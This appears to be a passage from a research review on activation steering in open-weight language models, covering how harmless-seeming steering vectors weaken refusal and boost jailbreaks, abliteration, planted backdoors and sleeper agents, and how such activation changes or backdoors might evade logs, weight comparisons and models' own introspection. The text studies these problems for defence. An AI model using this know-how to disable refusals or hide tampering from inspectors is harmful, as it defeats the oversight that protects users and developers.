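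The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features. In a comparison on one request with everything else held equal, steering with features produced harmful answers 1 to 4 percentage points more often than steering with random vectors. Over the full test set, both had a rate of 4.6%, although the features were applied at a later layer, where random vectors do less damage. Of the 1,000 features, 817 produced at least one harmful answer. The paper gives conflicting counts of the features that produced five or more, with 668 in a figure caption and 353 in the main text. The lower number is more plausible, since 387 of the random vectors reached five with the same average rate.

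The labels did not indicate which features would be harmful. Some of the most harmful features stood for "modal auxiliary verbs expressing possibility", for providing a list of options, and for brand identity. When the researchers turned up the brand identity feature through Goodfire's public interface, the model answered several harmful requests, sometimes after a disclaimer.

The most harmful feature made the model answer 35 of the 100 harmful requests. A feature that produced a harmful answer in one category was not much more likely than usual to produce one in another. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that screening features is impractical, because a test on a few requests would miss most of the problem. That seems too pessimistic for a company that offers a fixed set of features, since the researchers themselves tested 1,000 features on 100 requests, using 100,000 short replies from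 a small model. Keeping the tests up to date would be harder, because people keep thinking of new harmful requests.

### Steering towards JSON

Developers have little reason to steer a product in a random direction, so Xiong and colleagues tested two kinds of steering that a developer might want. One was meant to make a model answer in JSON, a standard text format that other software can read. The other was meant to make it refuse fewer innocent requests. They tested three open models on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench and scored the replies with HarmBench's judge, a version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned for the job. The table shows the attack success rates.

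| Model | No steering | Steered towards JSON | Steered towards compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 11.5% | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 20% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.2% | 15.5% | 25.5% |

The JSON column is better evidence than the last column, for the compliance vector, even though the last column has the biggest numbers. To build the compliance vector, Xiong and colleagues paired 100 harmless instructions with openings that refuse and openings that comply, and found the direction that separates the two. The result is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that a model answers harmful requests when its refusal direction is erased, so the compliance vector was likely to affect harmful requests as well as harmless ones.

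The JSON vector has no such connection with refusal. It is the average difference between the activations for a request with an instruction to use JSON and the activations for the same request without it. The strength was modest too. If $u$ is the JSON direction, scaled to length 1, and $\bar{z}$ is the average of $h \cdot u$ over requests that contain the instruction, the steered activation is

$$\tilde{h} = h + (\bar{z} - h \cdot u)\,u$$

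If the average is 5 and the current activation scores 2, the software adds 3. Along this direction, the activation ends up where a written JSON instruction would typically have put it. This makes it harder to attribute the result to the sheer size of the change, which is a fair suspicion with random vectors. The main experiments don't include the obvious control, which is to write the instruction in the prompt and leave the activations alone. If that weakened refusal just as much, the cause would be the format rather than the steering.

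The benefits of steering were rather small compared with the added risk. Steering Llama 3 to produce JSON raised its rate of valid output from 63% to 69%, but also raised the success rate of attacks on the model from 2% to 20%. Steering the same model towards compliance cut its refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero and raised the attack success rate to 38.5%. The benefit was larger for Gemma, whose refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%.

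Xiong and colleagues also ran existing automated jailbreaks against the steered models. These programs repeatedly rewrite a harmful request, using only the model's replies as feedback. The most effective one succeeded on 77% of requests with an unsteered Llama 2, 88.75% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering. Two weaker ones were tried on only 50 requests. With JSON steering, the success rate of one rose from 10% to 14% and the other from 20% to 26%, increases of two and three requests.

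On Llama 2, JSON steering added 11.5 points without the strongest jailbreak and 11.75 points with it. That looks more like addition than the "force multiplier" for jailbreaks that the paper describes. Steering looks more dangerous when measured by how often the model still resisted. The jailbreak alone failed on 23% of requests, but with compliance steering it failed on only 5%.

Xiong and colleagues think steering weakens refusal by changing the first few tokens of the reply, where safety training has most of its effect. They took 125 harmful replies and measured, token by token, how far steering changed the model's predictions. For both vectors, the divergence was largest at the start and soon levelled off. A simple possible explanation is that steering towards JSON makes the reply open with a curly bracket instead of an apology. The model could still refuse inside the JSON, but its safety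 training probably included few refusals of that kind. The measurement doesn't show that the early change causes the model to refuse less. Switching the steering on only after the opening words would help test that.

Their second piece of evidence is a two-dimensional map of the model's activations, on which 58.2% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side under JSON steering and 60.8% under compliance steering. The map uses t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances, so a boundary drawn on the map need not match any boundary that the model uses.

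For the version presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Xiong and colleagues added tests of vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning, and reported that these weakened safeguards too. They also softened their conclusion, from saying that harmless steering "systematically" erodes the safety margin to saying that it "can erode" it.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

Some steering vectors make models refuse less, and others make them refuse more. Li and colleagues built vectors for nine traits and tested them on six open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used the JailbreakBench requests, both as written and inside two simple published jailbreak templates. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge the replies. The biggest changes in attack success rate were a rise of 57 percentage points and a fall of 50. On requests without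 a template, the changes were mostly under 15 points.

The effect of steering was hard to predict from a trait's name. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised the rate, as one might guess, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems or opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered it. Although the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made the models look safer, Li and colleagues found that it also made the Qwen models refuse harmless requests much more often, so some of the apparent safety was just a greater tendency to refuse any request.

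A very simple model of refusal could account for changes in both directions. Suppose the model refuses when the dot product of its activation $h$ with a refusal direction $r$ is above some threshold. After steering with a vector $v$ at strength $m$, the dot product is

$$r \cdot (h + m\,v) = r \cdot h + m\,(r \cdot v)$$

The effect then depends only on $r \cdot v$, the overlap between the two directions. Adding $v$ increases refusals if it points partly along $r$, reduces them if it points partly against $r$, and has no effect if the two are at right angles.

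Li and colleagues tested this idea with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues' method gives for each model. If $R(m)$ is the attack success rate at strength $m$, the effect of a vector per unit of strength is

$$s = \frac{R(m) - R(-m)}{2m}$$

They fitted a straight line to predict $s$ from the cosine similarity between the vector and the refusal direction. With one of the jailbreak templates, the line explained at least 85% of the variance in $s$ for five of the six models. For Qwen 14B, a vector with a similarity of −0.1 would raise the attack success rate by about 18 percentage points more per unit of strength than a vector at a right angle to the refusal direction.

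With this template, the overlap did not predict the effect in the sixth model, Qwen 3B, but steering changed that model's rate by only 1.4 points on average, so there was little effect to explain. With the other template, or with no template, the overlap predicted the effect in all six models and explained between 61% and 98% of the variance. Each line was fitted to only nine vectors, so these percentages are imprecise, but a pattern that recurs across so many models is unlikely to be due to chance.

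Li and colleagues add that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap. With the first template, the slope of the line went from −125 in Qwen 7B to −193 in Qwen 32B. Without a template, the slopes showed no trend, at −22, −27, −20 and −29 from the smallest Qwen model to the largest. At least in this one family, size seems to affect how steering combines with a jailbreak, but not to matter much for steering alone.

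### Why two studies disagree about the overlap

Korznikov and colleagues had looked for the same overlap and found almost none. They compared the 30 features that broke the most refusals with Llama 3.1 8B's refusal direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.027, only slightly above the 0.016 typical of two random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional space (about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ dimensions). The researchers rejected the overlap explanation and suggested that steering disrupts how the middle layers arrive at a refusal.

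The different kinds of vector could account for most of this disagreement. A sparse autoencoder is meant to give each concept its own direction, so a feature for modal verbs should contain little else. A vector made by averaging examples of a trait also includes whatever else distinguishes those examples. Examples of sycophancy, for instance, also differ in how readily the assistant goes along with the user, which is close to the opposite of refusing. Li and colleagues' vectors had overlaps of both signs, some of them substantial, so differences in overlap could explain their different effects, but they can't explain different effects among features whose overlaps are all near zero.

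The effects also look different. Korznikov and colleagues added vectors that were long compared with the activations, and on average got harmful answers to fewer than one request in 20. A large enough push in any direction may disrupt a refusal, even if it has no component along $r$. But general disruption would not explain why one trait vector raises the attack success rate by tens of percentage points and another lowers it by as much. It is more likely that both mechanisms exist than that one of the studies is wrong.

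Some doubts remain about this reconciliation. Korznikov and colleagues compared only the 30 most harmful features with the refusal direction. A better test would use all 1,000, because features with small negative overlaps might still do more damage than those with small positive ones. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that more than one direction controls refusal, so the features may overlap with another of them. The two groups also measured overlap on different models. To settle the matter, someone would have to run both kinds of vector on the same model, with the same requests and judge.

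The JSON vector falls between the two kinds. It is a difference of averages, like the trait vectors, but there is no obvious reason for it to contain anything about refusal. Measuring its overlap with the refusal direction would be useful.

### Removing the overlap as a remedy

If the damage comes from overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction, a developer could remove that overlap before steering. Li and colleagues did this by projecting the refusal direction out of each steering vector. This correction leaves the model's own refusal signal in place, unlike the method of Arditi and colleagues, who projected the direction out of the model's activations.

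The correction helped slightly. It reduced the average size of the change in attack success rate by about 15 to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in Qwen 3B. For Qwen 14B with one of the templates, the average size fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

This is puzzling because the earlier result showed that the overlap explains 85% of the differences between vectors, so removing it should remove most of the effect. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why it doesn't. A vector that overlaps with one refusal direction probably also overlaps with related ones, which are not removed. Later layers may also rebuild the missing component from what is left. In either case, the overlap is a good warning sign but causes only part of the harm. Their measurement may also make the remedy look weaker than it is, because they averaged the size of every change, including changes of about a point, which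 are mostly noise, and changes from vectors that had little overlap to begin with.

A second test of the remedy comes from work on excessive refusal, such as when a model won't explain how to make a prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), Goyal and Daumé steered four open models of up to 8 billion parameters to stop such refusals, and tried to preserve justified ones. They compared five kinds of vector. Four used examples of the model refusing harmful requests, so that the vector would not push against those refusals. The fifth took the direction for mistaken refusals and removed its overlap with the direction for justified ones. They also chose the steering strengths that best separated innocent requests from harmful ones.

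The method worked by the usual tests. With the overlap removed, the models complied with between 7 and 28 percentage points more of the innocent requests they had tended to refuse, and their scores in general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful text, was used to measure the share of safe replies to plain harmful requests, which changed by between −3 and +5 points. Goyal and Daumé then put each of 25 known jailbreak prompts in front of each of 100 harmful requests, giving 2,500 combinations. The table shows the share of safe replies to these.

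| Model | No steering | Difference of averages | Overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 27% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 44% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92% | 77% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 60% | 44% | 50% |

Steering made every model easier to jailbreak, whichever vector the researchers used. Removing the overlap prevented only 3 to 6 points of a 15-to-28-point loss. The removal may not account for all of that improvement, because the two methods also apply their vectors differently, with one adding its vector and the other projecting it out. Still, two groups with different models, aims and judges found a similar, modest benefit.

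With the overlap removed, the Qwen model's safe replies to plain harmful requests rose from 88% to 93%, but its safe replies under the jailbreaks fell by 12 points. A developer who ran only the plain test would have wrongly concluded that steering had made the model safer.

To explain the difference, Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. Harmful requests with a jailbreak in front lay close to harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would also make it more willing to answer harmful ones with a jailbreak. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because in Zou and colleagues' jailbreak experiment the activations still showed which requests were harmful. That information may lie in directions the plot leaves out, in which case a better-designed vector could use it.

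As another remedy, Xiong and colleagues briefly tried including harmful requests in the data used to build the compliance vector. They report that the new vector weakened safety less than the original, with and without jailbreaks, and kept the benefit for harmless requests. Goyal and Daumé's experiments give reason for caution, because four of their five vectors already used such examples and the models still became easier to jailbreak.

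### Steering against hallucination and bias

All of these experiments measure refusal and little else about safety. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark formerly called SteeringControl, uses 18 datasets to measure nine aspects of safety, including refusal, bias, hallucination, flattery and moral judgement. The researchers used five methods to steer three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters towards one goal at a time, and measured the effects on the other aspects. Two of their goals were harmless ones, reducing hallucinations and reducing social bias. They also suppressed refusal on purpose, which is outside the scope of this section.

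They summarise the side effects in one number. If $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y'_d$ the score after it, then over the $n$ datasets that measure something other than the goal,

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\left(y'_d - y_d\right)^2}$$

If three scores stay the same and a fourth moves by 20 points, $E$ is 10. Squaring removes the sign, so a 20-point gain in safety on one measure gives the same $E$ as a 20-point loss. $E$ measures how much steering disturbs a model, but only the individual scores show whether the disturbance was harmful.

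Most successful attempts to reduce hallucination had few side effects, with one bad exception. Steering Llama 3.1 8B against answers that conflict with the text it was given left the model partly jailbroken, far more openly biased, and worse at simple moral questions. This happened even with conditional steering, a precaution in which the software applies the vector only to prompts that resemble a stored pattern. Hallucination steering also shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

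By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any steering setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts by more than a small amount. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination had more effect, but the side effects often more than doubled. The partly jailbroken Llama comes from runs without the filter. A developer who checks for unwanted changes on ordinary prompts may therefore avoid some of the damage, though with weaker steering.

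Reasoning scores were a poor warning sign. They moved by less than 2 points on average, whatever the goal of the steering, while measures of social behaviour and moral judgement moved much more. Korznikov and colleagues and Goyal and Daumé similarly found that MMLU scores held up while refusals failed. Li and colleagues also used MMLU to rule out general damage, but the check had little value for Gemma 7B, which scored 22% even without steering, below the 25% expected from guessing.

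### How far the results reach

All five studies used open-weight models, mostly with 2 to 8 billion parameters and none with more than 70 billion. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024. The studies didn't test the large commercial models of 2026, which outsiders cannot steer. They also don't show how a complete product would behave, since a company can filter a model's output as well as train it to refuse. Siu and colleagues cut every reply off after 64 tokens and didn't let the models reason first. A model that reasons before answering might recover from a harmful start, or its reasoning might make the answer more harmful.

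The groups used different automated judges and treated gibberish differently. Korznikov and colleagues counted it as safe, which lowers the attack success rate, while Li and colleagues left it out of the calculation. The rates of 4.6% for random vectors and 20% for JSON steering therefore aren't directly comparable. It is much more reliable to compare the same model with and without steering within each study.

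These results all depend on the steering strength, which the researchers chose. On a single request, random vectors got harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B 18% of the time at the highest strength that Korznikov and colleagues tried. At the low end, even steering with features got them only 0.2% of the time. An operator who needs only weak steering may never see the problem. But Goyal and Daumé chose strengths partly for how well they preserved refusals of plain harmful requests, and the models still became easier to jailbreak.

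Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened safety training, so the results don't show that the problem is specific to changing activations. A fair comparison would give one model the same harmless goal by steering, by fine-tuning and by a written instruction, and count the harmful answers each time. Without that comparison, a developer who drops steering for fear of side effects could end up with a method that has the same ones.

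Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers who steer a model treat the vector like a software patch, testing the model for safety with and without it, and again whenever the vector, its strength or the layers it acts on change. Goyal and Daumé's results suggest that these tests should include jailbreaks. Li and colleagues' results suggest that they should also include harmless requests, because a vector that seems to make a model safer may only be making it refuse more requests of every kind.

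## Tests of whether activation-level changes can be hidden

The researchers who measured these side effects knew that they were steering the model, so their tests don't show whether anyone else would have noticed. Detection depends on what an observer can see, and most experiments test whether an inspector who has the weights, or the model itself, can detect such changes. Claims about what users and providers could detect rest more on argument than on evidence.

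### What replies and logs reveal

In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) examines what users can infer from a model's text alone. Suppose one company runs an ordinary model and corrects its logits, while another trains a model to produce the corrected probabilities directly. Both services give the same replies with the same frequencies, so a user could not tell them apart from any number of replies. The proof covers only logit changes, but Camargo argues that hidden instructions, retrieved documents and activation steering create the same ambiguity.

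This result concerns identifying the source of a change, and a user might still notice that something changed. Suppose a shopping assistant recommended a certain brand in 20 of 100 answers last month and in 40 of 100 this month. A gap that large would arise by chance about twice in 1,000 cases, so a user who kept the old answers would have good reason to think something had changed. The user still couldn't tell whether the cause was a steering vector, a new system prompt or an updated model. A user without the old answers couldn't make the comparison at all.

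Some methods may be detectable from a model's text sooner than others. Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models included stray programming in their answers, which might have made a reader suspicious of them before the steered models. But Cao and colleagues were scoring harm and didn't ask anyone to spot the altered model.

A provider also has the prompts and logs, and Camargo compares the traces that different methods leave in them. A hidden system prompt takes up space in the text the model processes, and users sometimes get the model to repeat it. Steering and logit changes add no text, so an ordinary log of prompts and replies would show neither. Camargo lists timing measurements, token probabilities, controlled experiments and access to the serving software as ways to detect them.

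A provider knows about any steering vector it adds to its own model, but an employee or intruder could secretly alter the serving program. The provider could check for this by inspecting the program, or by rerunning logged conversations on a clean copy of the model and comparing the probabilities. Outsiders can do neither, but Camargo discusses cryptographic attestation, which lets a machine prove to them what software it is running. The paper is conceptual and reports no detection experiments.

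### Why averages miss narrow weaknesses

Siu, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *REPIT*, produced models with narrow weaknesses that standard safety benchmarks miss. The arithmetic of averages makes this unsurprising. If category $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of a benchmark's requests and has an attack success rate of $r_k$, the overall rate is

$$R = \sum_k w_k\,r_k$$

If one subject accounts for 1% of the requests and its rate of harmful answers rises from zero to 60%, $R$ rises by 0.6 percentage points. In a test of a few hundred requests, that is two or three extra harmful answers, which could easily be noise. If the benchmark has no requests on the subject, $R$ doesn't change.

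Reporting each category separately helps only if each category contains enough requests. If a model refuses all ten requests in a category, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. If it refuses all 100 of 100, the upper limit is about 3%. The rate for a category such as "fraud" is also an average over many kinds of fraud.

The average would hide a weakness in one subject regardless of how it got into the model. Fine-tuning or a system prompt could also make a model fail on one subject and pass on the others.

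The format of a test's questions can also cause it to miss knowledge that a model still has. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined 23 public models from which developers had tried to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), accuracy on a standard test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions fell towards chance, suggesting that the removal had worked. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer was still the most probable for most of the questions that the original model had got right.

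The same models passed one test and failed another that used the same questions, so the first test had missed knowledge that the models still had. The second test is also limited, because it doesn't measure whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack.

### Comparing a model with its original

An inspector who only compares weight files will miss a vector added to the activations while the model runs. But the serving program has to load and add that vector, so anyone who can read the program and its data could find it. This is ordinary software inspection, which would also turn up a hidden prompt or a logit bias. There seem to be no published measurements of how often inspectors succeed.

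There is more evidence on changes stored in the weights, mostly from work on backdoors. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a method that compares a fine-tuned model with its base model to find behaviour the fine-tuning introduced, without needing the fine-tuning data. On models with a backdoor that bypassed their safety training, the method stopped up to 100% of attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of inputs.

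In November 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that a backdoor can be much smaller than the changes fine-tuning makes. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that they stored one in fewer than ten neurons, and that the altered model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. A comparison with the original model could still reveal the backdoor, because it changed a few sets of weights a lot, while ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly. AI agents asked to audit the weights could also spot the edits, but the researchers considered the original weights necessary for reliable detection and said that no scan can prove a model safe.

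It is unclear how much to trust the AI auditors. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, objected that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. He also noted that a method that catches experimental edits might not catch an attacker who designs around it.

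Comparing a model's weights with the original's is less informative when the inspector already expects a difference. Abliterated models all differ from their originals because their makers edited the weights on purpose. If someone had also added a backdoor, the inspector would still see that the weights had changed, but would have to work out which changes did what.

### Looking for a backdoor without the original

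Sometimes the inspector has no clean copy of the model. Hughes, Xing and colleagues tested backdoor detection in this situation in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* (2026). They built a few hundred backdoored versions of six open models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the inspector has the weights and knows what harmful behaviour to look for, but doesn't know the trigger and can't see the training data.

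Hughes and colleagues measured the length of the refusal direction at each layer and found it almost the same in clean models and in models with a backdoor that switches off refusal. The differences were too small to use for detection. Two automated searches for the trigger found text that got harmful answers, but never the planted trigger. A third method, which measured how sharply each token interfered with the weights responsible for refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

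Detecting that something was wrong was much easier. In many of the models, a range of unrelated tokens also triggered harmful answers. TruthfulQA scores differed from those of models fine-tuned on clean data by between −7.5 and +10 points. These side effects may only reflect how crude the backdoors were. The researchers made them by inexpensive fine-tuning and expect more sophisticated backdoors to be harder to find.

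Hughes and colleagues also argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose. That claim is too strong when the inspector has the original weights, because *Watch the Weights* starts from the difference between two models and doesn't require knowledge of the attacker's goal. The claim is more plausible in the case Hughes and colleagues studied, where the inspector has only the suspect model.

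Microsoft has a scanner that can look for a backdoor without knowing its purpose. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes the method, which relies on the fact that models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out recurring phrases, and ranks them by whether they affect the model as a trigger would. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), a trigger draws the model's attention to itself and makes the output far less random. The scanner needs the model files and works best on backdoors with a fixed output. Because it looks for memorised training examples, its results may not carry over to backdoors that someone wrote directly into the weights.

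Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that are situations, such as the year being 2028, rather than fixed phrases. They used the model's internals to work backwards from the harmful action to the situation that sets it off. The method worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Trying to switch a backdoor off

Steering might also make a backdoor harmless even if no one knows its trigger. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind someone who downloads an abliterated model and cannot tell whether it also contains a backdoor.

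Anthropic had earlier reported that simple probes could detect "sleeper agents", its name for models with this kind of backdoor. Harabor and colleagues built their first direction from the six questions Anthropic had used for its probes. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. They found no single steering vector that switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would have little need for it.

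A direction that detects a property well may do little to change it, as Zou and colleagues found. The probe direction's failure in *Ghost Hunt* is therefore evidence against using it to remove the backdoor, but leaves open whether the probe could detect the backdoor.

Comparing the trigger direction with random directions was a sensible control. Any large enough push can disrupt a behaviour, so a direction that does no better than random ones has probably not isolated the backdoor. Doing better than random directions is weaker evidence that it has. *SteerCheck* (2026) points out that a vector can beat random directions of the same length because it is broadly disruptive, or because of how the researchers built it, and not because it captures the intended concept. Either explanation may also account for the trigger direction's advantage.

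Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Someone who used steering to remove harmful behaviour from a model could therefore make its writing much worse and still see it score well.

All these failures involve particular methods and models. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) prove a much stronger result. A backdoor can escape every efficient test, even one with full access to the weights, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (two cryptographic tools) exist and developers scramble their models with indistinguishability obfuscation before release. They call the construction purely theoretical. The proof concerns backdoors stored in scrambled models, so it doesn't show that a steering vector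 in an ordinary program is undetectable.

### Whether a model notices

A steered model might notice the change and report that something is wrong, which could help a user who suspects tampering. Noticing could also undermine safety tests that use steering, because the model might behave differently during the test. "Noticing" here means only that the model's answers depend reliably on whether someone has changed its activations, and it does not imply consciousness.

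Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. In some trials he added a vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and in others he added nothing. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, and only at the most favourable layer and strength. None of the production models falsely reported an injection in 100 control trials.

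Lindsey excluded the explanation that the model inferred the injection from its own output, as a model steered towards bread might do after it starts writing about bread. The model reported the injection at once, before the vector had affected the text in a way that could reveal it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution with open-weight models. They applied the vector only to earlier parts of the conversation and sampled no text while it was active, so any sign of it had to come from stored activations.

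A steered model may also say it detects an injected thought simply because the vector makes "yes" more likely. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports a test of this in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the steered model whether it had detected an injected thought, along with questions whose answer is obviously no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across layers and strengths, steering shifted both kinds of answer towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount (a correlation of 0.999), so the apparent detection in this model was an artefact of that shift.

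The artefact doesn't seem to explain the results for larger models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes tests of Gemma 3 27B with vectors for 500 concepts. The model raised no false alarms under several versions of the question, including one that told it to be conservative. For pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, it detected both the vector from one concept to the other and the reverse vector 23.3% of the time. This could not happen if detection depended on a single "yes" direction, because a vector and its opposite could not both trigger it.

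The ability to detect injections comes from later training. Before any such training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, training on pairs of better and worse answers produced real detection, but fine-tuning on example answers did not.

Training can also suppress a model's detection of changes to its activations. At a moderate injection strength, the ordinary Gemma detected 10.8% of injections. Abliteration, an edit that weakens safety training, raised this to 63.8%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. The researchers suggest that training models to deny having thoughts or inner states also makes them deny real changes.

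At these rates, the model's answers would be hard to use as an alarm. Suppose a provider asks the abliterated model the question in 1,000 conversations, one of which has been steered. The model would have about a two in three chance of detecting the steered conversation, but it would also raise false alarms in about 73 others, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Most of the test questions also made detection easier by telling the model what to look for. When researchers left out this context and asked only whether it noticed anything unusual, detection fell and false alarms rose.

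The scoring also matters. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) counts only coherent answers in its detection rates, and coherence falls as the injection gets stronger. Leaving out incoherent answers is reasonable when studying introspection, since gibberish contains no report, but a person reading the gibberish would know at once that something was wrong.

### Models trained to notice

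Fine-tuning can greatly raise the rate at which models detect injected vectors. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report whether someone had injected a vector and which concept it represented. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. None of the seven models reported an injection when there was none.

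A simple statistical model shows why strength and direction both matter. Activations vary from one prompt to the next even without steering, so a detector has to distinguish the added vector from normal variation. If the variation follows a bell curve, the difficulty depends on

$$\mathrm{SNR} = m\,\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, $m$ the strength, $v$ the vector and $\Sigma$ a matrix that describes how much activations normally vary in each direction. A push along a direction with little natural variation stands out more. Suppose the detector's threshold gives false alarms on 2.3% of inputs. It would catch 16% of injections with a ratio of 1, 50% with a ratio of 2 and 98% with a ratio of 4. Fonseca Rivera and Africa saw a similar jump in Gemma 2 9B, from almost no detection of weak vectors to over 90% for moderately strong ones.

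But the formula describes the best possible detector for a known vector, and the trained models had learned to recognise only certain directions. They detected vectors made by other methods if these pointed in much the same direction as the training vectors, but missed almost all others, even those of the same length. This is partly because the training examples included random vectors that the model was supposed to ignore. Ignoring them is a drawback for safety, since Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors can weaken refusal. This detector caught almost none of them, and one trained to report them might do better, at the risk of more false alarms.

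Fonseca Rivera and Africa also tested whether training a model to detect steering helps it resist steering. They steered five of the models towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions and measured how often each model gave the intended wrong answer.

| Model | Injections detected, before → after training | Steered to the wrong answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% → 95.5% | 21.2% → 34.8% |
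| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% → 90.8% | 14.1% → 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% → 85.5% | 24.2% → 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% → 50.0% | 33.0% → 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% → 43.3% | 33.0% → 42.6% |

All five models became easier to steer after fine-tuning, partly because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, while the fine-tuned ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly. The fine-tuning also did damage without any steering. Gemma's score on a school mathematics test fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%. When both versions of Qwen were steered with vectors that encouraged compliance, the fine-tuned one complied 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original.

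This training did not make the models resistant to injected vectors. It is less clear whether noticing a particular vector can help a model resist it. The vectors in the resistance tests differed from the concept vectors used to measure detection, so the models may not have noticed them. The training also did not reward resistance. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest training models to answer correctly despite an injected vector, but leave open whether the same model could also remain good at reporting it.

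### Making a forced answer seem intended

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closest to showing an activation change that conceals something. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply as though the model had written it, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added a "bread" vector to the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The activation change therefore removed the model's denial, which had been a sign of tampering with the text.

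This is a real but narrow form of concealment, because it affected only the model's own account of its answer. Anyone with the provider's records could still see that the word had been inserted, and anyone who could inspect the serving program could find the vector. Still, the result suggests that investigators should not rely on a model's explanation of its behaviour if someone may have had access to its activations.

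### Detection at equal effect

No published study appears to show that activation changes are harder to detect than prompts, fine-tuning or logit changes that have the same effect. Studies of model introspection test only injected vectors, and studies of backdoors test only stored changes. None tests the same inspector on several kinds of change.

If two methods produce exactly the same probabilities, an observer who sees only text or probabilities must find them equally hard to detect. Only an observer who sees more could find one harder to detect than the other. A vector added at run time does not appear in the prompt log or the weight file. This makes it harder to detect than a hidden instruction for an observer with the full prompt log, and harder to detect than fine-tuning for an observer with the weight file. It has no such advantage over a logit change, which also leaves the prompts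 and weights unchanged and must also exist in the serving program.

Steering may be easier to detect from inside the model than a logit change, because a steering vector alters the activations directly, and a probe or the model itself could detect that.

An experiment could test these expectations by adjusting a prompt, a fine-tuned model, a logit change and a steering vector until each caused the same rise in harmful answers. Inspectors with fixed levels of access would then try to tell the altered systems from unaltered ones. The effects would have to match because otherwise a change could seem well hidden only because it was weak. The experiment would also have to count false alarms, since an inspector who called every system altered would never miss one.

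## What has happened with open-weight models

People who weaken a published model's safety training usually do so openly. They upload the altered copy to Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, under a name that advertises the change. In tests, these "abliterated" models rarely refuse anything. It is much harder to find out how people use them, because most run on private computers where neither the developer nor Hugging Face can see what users ask.

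### From an experiment to a file

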